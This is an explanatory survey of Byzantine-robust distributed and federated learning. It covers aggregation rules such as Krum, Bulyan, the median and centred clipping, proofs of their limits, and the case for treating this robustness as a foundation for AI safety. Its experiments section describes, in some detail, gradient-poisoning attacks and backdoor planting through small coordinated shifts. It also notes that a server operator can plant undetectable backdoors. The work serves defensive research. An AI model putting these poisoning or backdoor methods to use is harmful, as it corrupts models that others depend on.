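# Byzantine-robust distributed machine learning as a foundation for AI safety

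## The case for robust distributed learning as a basis for AI safety

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of how to train a model correctly when some of the machines or people contributing to the training are faulty or malicious. It draws on fault tolerance in distributed computing and on robust statistics, which estimates quantities such as a mean from partly corrupted data. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, developed much of the theory from 2017 onwards. Two of them, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and Lê Nguyên Hoang, have argued that AI cannot be made safe without this kind of robustness.

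### Training with workers nobody can vouch for

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, d, is the model's dimension, and large models have billions or more. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on examples. At each step, the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random sample of data, uses it to estimate the gradient (the vector describing how the error changes with each parameter), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

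One machine is often too slow for this, so engineers divide the work. In the arrangement that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, analysed, a server holds the parameters and n workers hold the data. In each round t the server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient $V_i^t$ from its own data and sends it back. The server then combines the n vectors with an aggregation rule F and updates the model:

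$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t \, F(V_1^t, \dots, V_n^t),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the size of the step. In ordinary practice F is the average. Federated learning runs a similar loop with participants, such as phones or hospitals, that keep their data and send only model updates. The server never sees the data and so has nothing to check an update against.

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals of the Byzantine army must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. A Byzantine failure is therefore one in which a component may do anything. Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to training. They assume a reliable server and n workers, up to f of which may collude and send any vectors, with full knowledge of the aggregation rule and of what the honest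 workers have sent. The same assumption covers ordinary faults, such as a stalled process or a badly drawn sample, so the designer does not have to guess which fault will occur.

The classical remedy for such failures is replication, in which every machine carries out the same agreed steps. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this suits training badly. If all workers must agree on the data and recompute the same update, they gain nothing by dividing the work. If they agree only on the update, nobody can tell whether it came from real data. The aggregation rule F must therefore provide the protection. Averaging provides none, because a single Byzantine worker can set the average to any vector.

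All these attacks happen during training. Evasion attacks instead feed a finished model inputs on which it errs, such as an image altered slightly so that a classifier misreads it. Byzantine robustness does not defend against those. During training, an attacker may poison the data while following the procedure correctly, or may send a crafted gradient that need not come from any dataset. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which El Mhamdi co-wrote, cites results suggesting that the two are equivalent in important respects, and that poisoning works even when one machine does all the training. This matters for the safety argument because the theory would then apply to a model that one company trains in its own data centre on text from the web, with the people who wrote the text in the role of the workers.

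### The book and its roadmap

El Mhamdi did a doctorate in EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, which Rachid Guerraoui leads. Hoang is a mathematician who runs a popular science channel on YouTube. The subtitle of their book for general readers, *Le fabuleux chantier* (Hoang and El Mhamdi, 2019), translates as "making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial". Before publishing it, they posted an outline on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism. In the outline they argue that making AI beneficial is urgent and a huge challenge, and conclude from this that all sorts of talented people, technical or not, should get the best conditions for helping.

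The case for urgency rests mainly on systems already in use. The outline's chief example is YouTube's recommender, the algorithm that selects which videos to show. According to the outline, two billion users watch more than a billion hours of video a day, and 70 per cent of views follow a recommendation. It lists side effects including the spread of anti-vaccination material and of hostility to minorities in Myanmar. These harms were the basis for a working title that began "AI kills", which the authors dropped after forum readers objected. They also gave human-level AI by 2025 a probability of at least 1 per cent, but noted that the case for urgency did not depend on it.

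Robustness appears in two places in the outline, neither of them central. Chapter 10 argues that alignment, meaning that an AI's objective reflects human values, is "nearly a necessary and sufficient condition" for making powerful AI robustly beneficial. The next five chapters form the roadmap. Chapter 11 covers data quality, including adversarial machine learning. Chapters 12 to 14 cover voting on objectives, the gap between what people want and what they would want to want, and systems that tamper with their own rewards. Chapter 15 presents decentralization as one more challenge and mentions Byzantine fault tolerance by name. EPFL's article on the published book, *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, gives the theme more weight, listing distribution and decentralization as key recommendations for making recommenders resilient to single points of failure. Calling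 them a foundation for AI safety is a stronger claim that needs its own argument.

### The argument, step by step

The group's writings supply the parts of such an argument:

1. *Influential AI learns from many people and runs on many machines.* Recommenders learn from their users' behaviour. Language models learn from their users' prose: El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, report that social media conversations made up half the training data of Google's Pathways Language Model and webpages another 27 per cent, against 4 per cent for Wikipedia. The pull towards such data is arithmetical. A billion people writing 300 words a day produce about $10^{15}$ words in a decade, a hundred times the content of all books.

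2. *Some of these people and machines are faulty or hostile.* Facebook removed some six billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. The incentive also grows with the stakes, because the more an algorithm influences, the more a manipulator gains by biasing what it learns.

3. *Aligning AI with human judgments means collecting and combining judgments from the same crowd.* People disagree about what an algorithm should promote, so somebody must aggregate their answers, and the answers arrive over the same internet as the fake accounts.

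4. *Alignment without robust aggregation is therefore open to capture.* Whoever controls enough of the inputs, or just one input if the rule is an average, sets the objective that the system then pursues competently.

The inference holds if the premises do. The first two are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on step 3. A developer could take judgments from a few hundred vetted and paid raters, or write down the desired behaviour itself, and would then have far fewer people to guard against. But a few hundred people, or one company, would then decide what billions see. El Mhamdi and Hoang want the objective to come from a broad public, which almost immediately implies a need for robust aggregation. Someone who accepts a narrow source of judgments needs it less at this step, but still faces the untrusted training data of step 1.

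### Robustness inside the reward

Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, had already sketched where Byzantine resilience would fit in a complete system. The roadmap, revised in 2020, splits alignment into five jobs: collecting data, inferring the state of the world from it, scoring how desirable that state is, turning the scores into rewards, and choosing actions that maximize the rewards. Poisoning threatens the second job, and Hoang proposes robust statistics together with cryptographic signatures that certify where data came from. For the third, one candidate is majority judgment, a voting method that gives each option the median of its scores. The median has the property that Byzantine robustness requires, since a minority of voters with extreme scores cannot move it outside the range of the other voters' scores.

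The more original proposal is to duplicate the components. If a single program computes the rewards, one crash or intrusion corrupts everything downstream. Hoang would have many programs compute them and a robust rule combine the results, so that a few hacked copies change little. The roadmap also identifies an upgrade problem, in which newcomers may behave well until they are numerous enough to take over. A second difficulty is that the guarantee depends on how many components are bad, regardless of why. A hundred copies of one reward program share its mistakes, so on an input that triggers such a mistake they all fail together and f jumps from zero to n. Duplication therefore protects against intruders and broken hardware, but it helps against a design error only if the copies differ in design.

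### Tournesol

The most concrete attempt to put the argument into practice is the platform Tournesol. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, describe it as a way to build a large, secure database of human judgments, on the premise that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Contributors pick two YouTube videos and move a slider from 0 to 100 to show which one should be widely recommended and how strongly they think so. They may also compare the videos on nine other criteria, such as reliability.

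The platform computes a personal score $\theta_{nv}$ for each contributor n and video v, and a global score $\rho_v$ for the video, by minimizing a loss. One part of the loss fits each contributor's comparisons. The part that matters for robustness is

$$\lambda \sum_{n,v} w_{nv}\,|\theta_{nv} - \rho_v| \; + \; \nu\lambda \sum_v \rho_v^2 .$$

The absolute value limits each contributor's influence. It makes a contributor's score pull on the global score with strength $\lambda w_{nv}$, regardless of the distance between them. A squared difference would pull harder as that distance grew, and so would reward exaggeration. The weight $w_{nv}$ stays below 1, reaching one half after three comparisons involving the video and three quarters after nine. The squared term keeps global scores near zero until several people have rated the video. With the 2021 settings, $\lambda = \nu = 1$, a lone contributor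 can raise an otherwise unrated video's score to at most $w_{nv}/2$, which is under half a point, however extreme the ratings. As the number of contributors grows and each makes more comparisons, the global score approaches the median of the personal scores.

By the same arithmetic, ten accounts that agree can lift that video to nearly five points, whether they belong to ten people or to one. Tournesol therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person. In 2021 it did so mainly by accepting verified email addresses from a list of trusted domains, including those of EPFL and the World Health Organization. Hoang and colleagues call this highly imperfect. It does not rule out fake accounts, and it excludes most potential contributors, including everyone whose only address is at Gmail. They also expected young, male, technically minded volunteers to dominate the ratings, a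 distortion that involves no attacker and that a median does not remove.

Tournesol's designers write that no algorithm, including robust aggregation, can protect against a majority of malicious sources. Something outside the algorithm has to keep the attackers in the minority. Their "essential foundation" for safe and ethical algorithms is the database, with the verification and public participation that go into it. The aggregation rule helps make that database trustworthy.

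A textbook from the same laboratory has a narrower scope. *Robust Machine Learning: Distributed Methods for Safe AI* (Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot, 2024) covers threats from hardware and software bugs, data poisoning, and a malicious player who controls some of the machines. Guerraoui and colleagues offer a "clear foundation" for their own research field. Safety in this sense means that training produces a model close to the one the honest participants' data would have produced.

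### Whether a robustly trained system has a good objective

The main objection to treating robustness as a basis for AI safety is that training on honest data may still produce a harmful model. Suppose a company trains a recommender to maximize watch time, every worker is honest, and the aggregation rule is perfect. The recommender will be excellent at maximizing watch time, and it will also cause whatever polarization or addiction comes with that. Most of the harms in the early chapters of the outline are of this sort. The outline describes them as side effects of maximizing attention, and nobody had to send a false gradient to cause them. Robust training could even make matters worse in one respect, since it would protect a harmful objective from interference as well as it protects a good one.

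Hoang concedes in the roadmap that a well-designed learner is only an effective optimizer, which is "no guarantee of safety or alignment". Advocates of robust learning respond that robustness to bad participants is one requirement among several. Hoang lists eight things an aligned system must withstand: software bugs, flawed models of the world, reward hacking, biased data, unforeseen side effects, changed circumstances, adversarial attacks and moral uncertainty. Byzantine-robust aggregation partly addresses perhaps three of these (bugs, biased data and attacks). It still matters because the weakest component often limits the whole system, and a carefully chosen objective does little good if strangers can rewrite it.

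This is a fair answer to the charge that robustness is useless, but it concedes that robustness is not enough. It also leaves a harder version of the objection unanswered. Even when the objective comes from a broad public and the attackers are few, a robust rule recovers what the honest majority said, and that majority may be hasty or wrong. For this reason, Chapter 13 of the outline argues against taking declared preferences as the goal. Tournesol's designers record how long contributors take and how they move the slider, hoping to learn to separate considered judgments from quick ones, but in 2021 that was still a research plan. The last step, turning the scores into an objective that a powerful system could safely maximize, was also still a plan. Hoang and colleagues thought a trustworthy database was critical for alignment but wrote that it was unclear how best to use one.

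## Theorems: what a robust aggregation rule can and cannot guarantee

The aggregation rule is the part of this programme that comes with proofs, and the first of them concerns the failure of averaging. Suppose the server combines the workers' vectors with any fixed non-zero weights, $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$. The average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. The attacker waits for the honest vectors and sends

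$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

The weighted sum then equals U. Setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would stop the attack, but, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which worker is Byzantine.

A natural alternative is to output the submitted vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This rule withstands one attacker but not two. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the average, so the rule picks whichever submitted vector is nearest the average. One attacker can therefore move the average far from the honest vectors while the other submits a vector equal to the new average. For example, if five honest workers send the one-dimensional gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and one attacker sends 100, the other attacker can send 17.6. This is the average of all seven numbers, so the rule selects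 it.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, leaves distant vectors out of the comparison. Each worker i's score is the sum of the squared distances from $V_i$ to the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it, and Krum outputs the vector with the lowest score.

Suppose the five honest workers send the same values as before and both attackers send 10. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours:

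| Value sent | Three nearest others | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 (each attacker) | 10, 1.5, 1.2 | 149.69 |

Krum outputs 1.0. The honest average is 1.12, and the plain average of all seven values is about 3.66. The attackers fail because each has only one accomplice nearby, so it must count two honest workers as neighbours. In general, an attacker has at most f − 1 accomplices, and the requirement n ≥ 2f + 3 ensures that at least two of the neighbours it counts are honest.

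Attackers do better by sending less extreme values. If both send 1.45, each scores 0.065 and Krum outputs 1.45. The rule therefore keeps attackers close to the honest values but lets them choose where, and they have more room to do so as the dimension grows. Bulyan, a later rule by El Mhamdi and two colleagues, is meant to reduce this room. Krum's main practical merit is that its computation time grows only in proportion to d. Searching for the tightest cluster of n − f vectors would also resist attack, but the number of clusters to check grows exponentially with n.

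The theorem about Krum assumes that the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient g, with an expected squared error of $d\sigma^2$. It requires n ≥ 2f + 3 and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt d\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f)^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

Under these conditions, Krum's expected output has a positive component along g, so steps in the direction opposite to the output reduce the model's error on average. The theorem also limits how often the output can be very large.

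The condition on the gradient is strict. For n = 7 and f = 2, η is √54, or about 7.35, so the true gradient must be more than seven times as long as the typical error of a single worker. The example above does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not guarantee Krum's good result there. The honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the gradient would have to be longer than about 1.9, but its length is only about 1.12.

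The condition also becomes harder to meet as training proceeds, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise does not. Blanchard and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that the model reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat" relative to the noise. Larger samples shrink that region slowly, since halving the noise takes four times the data. Adding workers does not help if the same share of them is Byzantine, because η then grows in proportion to n.

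### A common measure for all rules

Each early rule came with its own theorem, which made comparison difficult. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that covers most of them. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and every set S of n − f workers,

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i-\bar g_S\|^2,$$

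where $\bar g_S$ is the average over S. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest vectors. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest.

No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). To show this, suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the honest workers are the ones who sent 0, their spread is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the f who sent 1 and n − 2f of the others. Their average is f/(n − f) and their spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still outputs 0, and putting these numbers into the inequality gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

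Allouah and colleagues also worked out a κ for which each of the familiar rules meets the definition. With 100 workers the figures are:

| Rule | Proven κ | 1 Byzantine | 10 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n−2f) | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n−2f) · (1+f/(n−2f)) | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Median | 4(1+f/(n−2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Krum (slightly adapted) | 6(1+f/(n−2f)) | 6.1 | 6.8 |

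The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. The median and Krum hardly improve when attackers are rare, which is a limitation of the rules rather than of the proofs. If half the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, a single attacker who sends +1 makes both rules output +1, although the honest average is 0. Allouah and colleagues address this with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours (itself included) before applying the rule. This brings κ down to the order of f/n.

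Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use a stricter version of the definition:

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the vectors in S, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most. The earlier definition adds up the variances in all d directions. When the noise is the same in every direction, that sum is d times the largest eigenvalue, so for a model with a billion parameters the stricter guarantee is a billion times tighter. The lower limit on κ is the same. One rule that does well by this standard averages the n − f gradients whose largest eigenvalue is smallest, but with 100 workers and 10 attackers a direct search would have to examine about 17 trillion subsets.

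### Noise, momentum and the error that remains

Honest gradients differ because each worker estimates its gradient from a small random sample and because the workers hold different data. Krum's theorem accounts only for the sampling noise, so it doesn't cover workers such as phones or hospitals, whose data also differ.

Work published in 2026 separates the two effects. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, assume that the honest workers' true gradients have a spread of at most $G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2$, where g is their average. G measures the disagreement that persists even where the average gradient is zero, and B the disagreement that scales with the gradient. With σ² now standing for the whole variance of one worker's gradient, they show that the squared gradient settles at a level of order

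$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

however long training continues. If each worker instead sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as local momentum, the σ² term fades with time and $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ remains. Averaging over time removes noise because the noise is different at each step. It cannot remove a difference between two hospitals' patients, which is there at every step.

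Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no analysis can improve on these levels for (f, κ)-robust rules in general. Robust rules can do worse than plain averaging even without an attack. In a test on handwritten digits with 17 honest workers and no attackers, they fell noticeably short of it when the workers held very different data, with or without momentum.

Putting the smallest possible κ into the last expression gives $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which becomes infinite when the Byzantine share f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cite a proof that no distributed algorithm can give a guarantee beyond that share. The limit is therefore half the workers, the figure usually quoted, only when B is zero, and it falls to one worker in ten when B² = 8. Gaucher and colleagues themselves show that robust aggregation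 amounts to ordinary gradient descent with a slightly wrong gradient, and that this is enough to reach the best possible error up to a constant factor.

The remaining error does not seem specific to one training method. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) finds a similar term for heterogeneity with Muon, a newer optimizer that has performed well on large language models. These results mostly concern error on the training data. For error on new data, Boudou and colleagues show that crafted gradients can do more harm than poisoned data, with a proof that covers the case where at least a third of the workers are Byzantine.

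### Honest minorities

Heterogeneity sets this limit because an unusual honest worker can look exactly like an attacker. In their survey of large AI models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations. Suppose 100 people, up to 10 of whom may be attackers, each submit a number, and 90 submit −1 while 10 submit +1.

Suppose a server receives 100 numbers, ninety equal to −1 and ten equal to +1. If the ten come from attackers, the honest average is −1. If the ten are honest and ten of the ninety come from attackers copying the majority, the honest average is about −0.78. The server must give the same output in both cases because it receives the same numbers, so its error is at least 0.11 in one of them. For vectors of length up to Δ, with f attackers among n senders, the same argument gives an unavoidable error of $f\Delta/(n-f)$.

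A server could compromise and output −0.89, but an (f, κ)-robust rule must output exactly −1, because the ninety agree perfectly and the definition allows no error when their spread is zero. The ten dissenters then have no influence, even though they are honest. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, acknowledge this as a limitation of all Byzantine learning algorithms, which by filtering out outliers "may discard minorities with vastly diverging views".

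Better aggregation cannot distinguish an honest minority from an attack, because the information needed to do so is not in the numbers. This hardly matters when the outlier is a broken sensor, but it matters a great deal for a programme that wants to combine the moral and political judgments of a broad public, where the outliers may be the people most affected. The missing information has to come from outside, for instance from identity checks like Tournesol's. Such checks allow the designer to assume a smaller f, so smaller minorities are safe from being treated as an attack.

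An honest majority is enough for secure learning if all users' data come from the same distribution and each user has plenty of it. The survey argues that language data are far from meeting these conditions. People complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, and more data from each person would not make them agree. Small samples make users' gradients differ even more. A gradient computed from a user's m examples typically differs from that user's true gradient by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where σ is the noise per coordinate and d, the number of coordinates, is usually far larger than m.

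In the survey's numerical example, one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters. No rule can then guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶. This assumes that honest vectors have lengths of up to about the square root of the number of parameters, which here is a million. A squared error of 10⁶ is a distance of 1,000, or 0.1 per cent of that length. The squared error is large mostly because it sums over a trillion coordinates, each of which moves by about a thousandth of its typical size.

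The shift still deserves attention. Averaging a million honest but unrelated gradients leaves a random error of about the same size, but that error does little harm to training because its direction varies from step to step, while an attacker can push in the same direction every time. Whether that changes the model's behavior in a way that matters depends on the direction of the shift, and the theorem gives only its distance.

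### The number of parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for simpler models. In linear regression, the model predicts a number y from a list of d features x using a weight vector α. Suppose the training data contain H honest examples and P poisoned ones, and the server takes the geometric median of the individual examples' gradients, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Each gradient then pulls on the result with a strength of one, regardless of its length.

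An attacker who wants training to end at a chosen model α can submit ordinary-looking features x labeled with α's predictions. α fits these examples perfectly, so their gradients at α are zero. If the pulls of the honest gradients add up to a vector of length at most P, the geometric median is also zero and training stops at α.

One would expect honest examples to win this contest easily, since there are H of them. But each one corrects the model only along its own features, and in a space of many dimensions random directions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the pulls largely cancel. Hoang proves that the average honest pull is no longer than about 12/√d. With an allowance for chance, the attacker needs P ≥ 13H/√d, which rearranges to

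$$d \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

Above a certain number of parameters, poisoners can, with high probability, make any model they choose a stopping point of training. The result also holds for logistic regression and for the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging. With a hundred honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

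The theorem's assumptions limit its scope considerably. The honest features must be spread evenly in all directions, and the attacker must control the features as well as the labels. The theorem also requires H ≥ 6272 d ln d, where H is the number of honest examples and d the number of parameters. For a model with 1.69 million parameters, that is about 150 billion honest examples, so the theorem does not cover training such a model on a million honest and ten thousand poisoned examples, even though they have the right ratio. It also shows only that training would stay at the attacker's model after reaching it, not that it would get there.

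Hoang's experiments suggest that the danger extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In linear regression with 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 parameters, two poisoned examples badly damaged a model trained with the trimmed mean, the best of the familiar rules in the table above. The attack used crafted gradients, which poisoned examples can reproduce in these models. A small κ helps little when it multiplies a very large spread, and gradients computed from single examples are very spread out. Pooling each person's examples before aggregating should help, because each honest gradient then carries more information, but Hoang only conjectures how large the gain is.

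The argument for neural networks is only informal, and Hoang expects their threshold to be higher. The paper's suggestion that models trained in hostile settings should not exceed billions of parameters therefore extrapolates from linear models. It is more a reason to look for the effect in large networks than to assume it occurs.

### Training without a trusted server

All of these results assume that the server is trustworthy, which is a strong assumption if the worry is about who controls AI. The survey by El-Mhamdi and colleagues cites a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever runs the central server can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in practice.

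*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* studies learning without a central server. Each of n machines holds its own data and copy of the model, and the machines exchange vectors directly. Messages may take any length of time to arrive, and a Byzantine machine may send different vectors to different recipients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learning under these conditions is equivalent to a simpler problem they call averaging agreement. In this problem, each machine starts with a vector, and the honest machines must end with vectors that are close to one another and whose average is close to the average of the honest starting vectors.

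The machines can learn by running an averaging agreement procedure twice in each round, first on their gradients and then on their parameters, so that their models do not drift apart. Conversely, a learning algorithm can solve averaging agreement if each machine defines its error as the squared distance between the model and its own starting vector, because the model with the least total error is then the average of the starting vectors. Any impossibility result for averaging agreement therefore also applies to learning.

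One such result is that n must be at least 3f + 1 when there is no known limit on how long messages take to arrive. A machine cannot wait for all n messages, since the f Byzantine machines may never send theirs, so it must proceed with n − f. The f missing messages may all be from honest machines with slow connections. In that case, f of the messages it has received come from attackers and n − 2f from honest machines, so the honest messages are a majority only if n > 3f. If messages arrive within a known time, 2f + 1 machines suffice, as they do with a trusted server.

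Heterogeneity still limits accuracy. With reliable timing, no procedure can guarantee an error below f/(n − f) times the largest distance between honest vectors. Without reliable timing, this lower bound doubles. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithm for n ≥ 3f + 1 also requires many more messages. In their tests, which allowed for one Byzantine machine, it made training slightly more than ten times slower than plain averaging did.

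## Experiments: attacks and defences in federated learning

The theorems limit the damage any attacker can do, but the limits are often too loose to predict the effect of a particular attack. Researchers therefore also train small models with simulated workers, some of which attack. Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both have ten classes, so a model that guesses at random is right about 10 per cent of the time.

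### One bad coordinate

Krum selects gradients by their distance from one another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that distance does not distinguish many small differences from one large one. If two honest gradients differ by about s in each of d coordinates, the distance between them is about s√d. A malicious vector can be that same distance from the honest average by matching it in every coordinate but one and being off by s√d in that one. With a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so that coordinate can be off by a thousand times the usual difference.

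Such an attack does not contradict the proof that training with Krum converges. Training still settles where the error surface is nearly flat, but a neural network's error surface has many flat places, some of which correspond to useless models.

The attacker in these experiments could read every honest gradient before sending its own. On CIFAR-10, with a network of about a million parameters, 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine ones, Krum's accuracy fell by 33 per cent. GeoMed, which outputs the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others, produced no useful model. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but the models trained with either rule were still useless 950 rounds later. An exhaustive search for the tightest cluster of gradients preserved accuracy, but El Mhamdi and colleagues tested it with only 11 workers. With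 57 workers, one round would have taken more than five months.

Their repair, Bulyan, first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting the chosen gradient aside each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. Then, for each coordinate, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. With 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, the first step keeps 21 gradients and the second averages three values per coordinate. At most 9 of the 21 gradients come from attackers, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values, and an extreme value in a single coordinate is left out of the average.

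Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so just under a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine, compared with just under half for Krum. In return, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest worker's value is of order σ/√d in every coordinate, where σ is the typical size of a worker's error across all d coordinates. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, honest workers ordinarily differ from each other by about this much in each one.

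With 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, the attack had no effect on Bulyan on either dataset. On MNIST, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging the honest gradients alone, while Krum and GeoMed failed with large training steps and learned slowly with smaller ones, though the smaller steps let them withstand the attack. Bulyan slows training somewhat when nobody attacks, but El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the slowdown became small once each worker used 24 images per round on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

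### Small shifts and wrong directions

Bulyan's bound applies to one coordinate at a time. An attacker who shifts all d coordinates by σ/√d still moves the gradient by σ in total, which is as much as one worker's entire error. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* how much damage such small shifts can do. In each coordinate, a few honest workers lie far from the honest average. If the attackers all report the same value, slightly to one side of the average but closer to it than those few, a rule that discards outliers will tend to discard honest workers first. The attackers can estimate the average and the spread from their own workers' data, so they do not need to see anyone else's.

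Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers and the same networks as the Bulyan experiments. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy. The attack reduced this by 66 per cent under Krum, to about 20 per cent; by 52 per cent under Bulyan, to about 29 per cent; and by 45 per cent under the trimmed mean. Plain averaging is useless against cruder attacks, but it did best here, losing 28 per cent, because it diluted the shift among all the workers.

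The same small shifts can hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. With 12 of the 51 workers corrupted, CIFAR-10 models trained under the three robust rules gave the attacker's label to 81–95 per cent of images with a bright square in one corner. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points, a drop that someone training a new model could easily miss.

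*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) studies the direction of the update. As the true gradient shrinks, it can become smaller than the error an aggregation rule permits. The rule's output can then point the opposite way, so that training makes the model worse. For example, if three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the honest average is 0.1 but the median of all five values is −0.1.

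In their CIFAR-10 experiments, 25 workers trained a small network, and the attackers, who could see all the honest gradients, sent reversed copies of the honest average. Twelve attackers defeated the median whether the copies were a tenth or ten times the length of the original. Eleven attackers defeated Krum with copies up to the length of the original, but Krum rejected copies ten times as long. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against reversed gradients, but had used long ones.

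Minghong Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored their attack to the server's aggregation rule. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attackers estimate which way honest training would move each parameter and push it the other way as far as the rule allows. If they do not know the rule, they assume one. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data and one gradient per worker in each round. It reduced average accuracy across the defences they tried from 63.0 to 29.1 per cent, the largest drop among the eight gradient attacks they tested.

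### Momentum, clipping and bucketing

A shift that can't be detected in one round may be detectable over many, because the noise in honest workers' gradients averages out and the shift does not. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a defence has to use this fact. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all ignore which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds. Against any such rule, given enough workers, attackers who make up a fraction δ of them can keep the model's expected error above its minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here μ measures how sharply the error surface curves.

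With local momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, which includes information from earlier rounds that the defence would otherwise lack. In a common setting, each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in this average. This reduces the variance of independent noise by a factor of 19, so a constant shift equal to one standard deviation of the original noise is more than four standard deviations of the averaged noise.

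Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result v and computes

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector from worker i and τ is a chosen radius. A vector within τ of v counts in full. One further away still pulls on the result, but with a strength of only τ/n regardless of its distance. Clipping was not enough by itself: without momentum, it too lost considerable accuracy to the small-shift attack on CIFAR-10.

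Clipping also addresses a failure that can occur without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Every worker was honest, yet models trained with Krum or either of two kinds of median learned only the two most common digits. Anyone can reproduce this example of the honest-minorities problem with a standard dataset.

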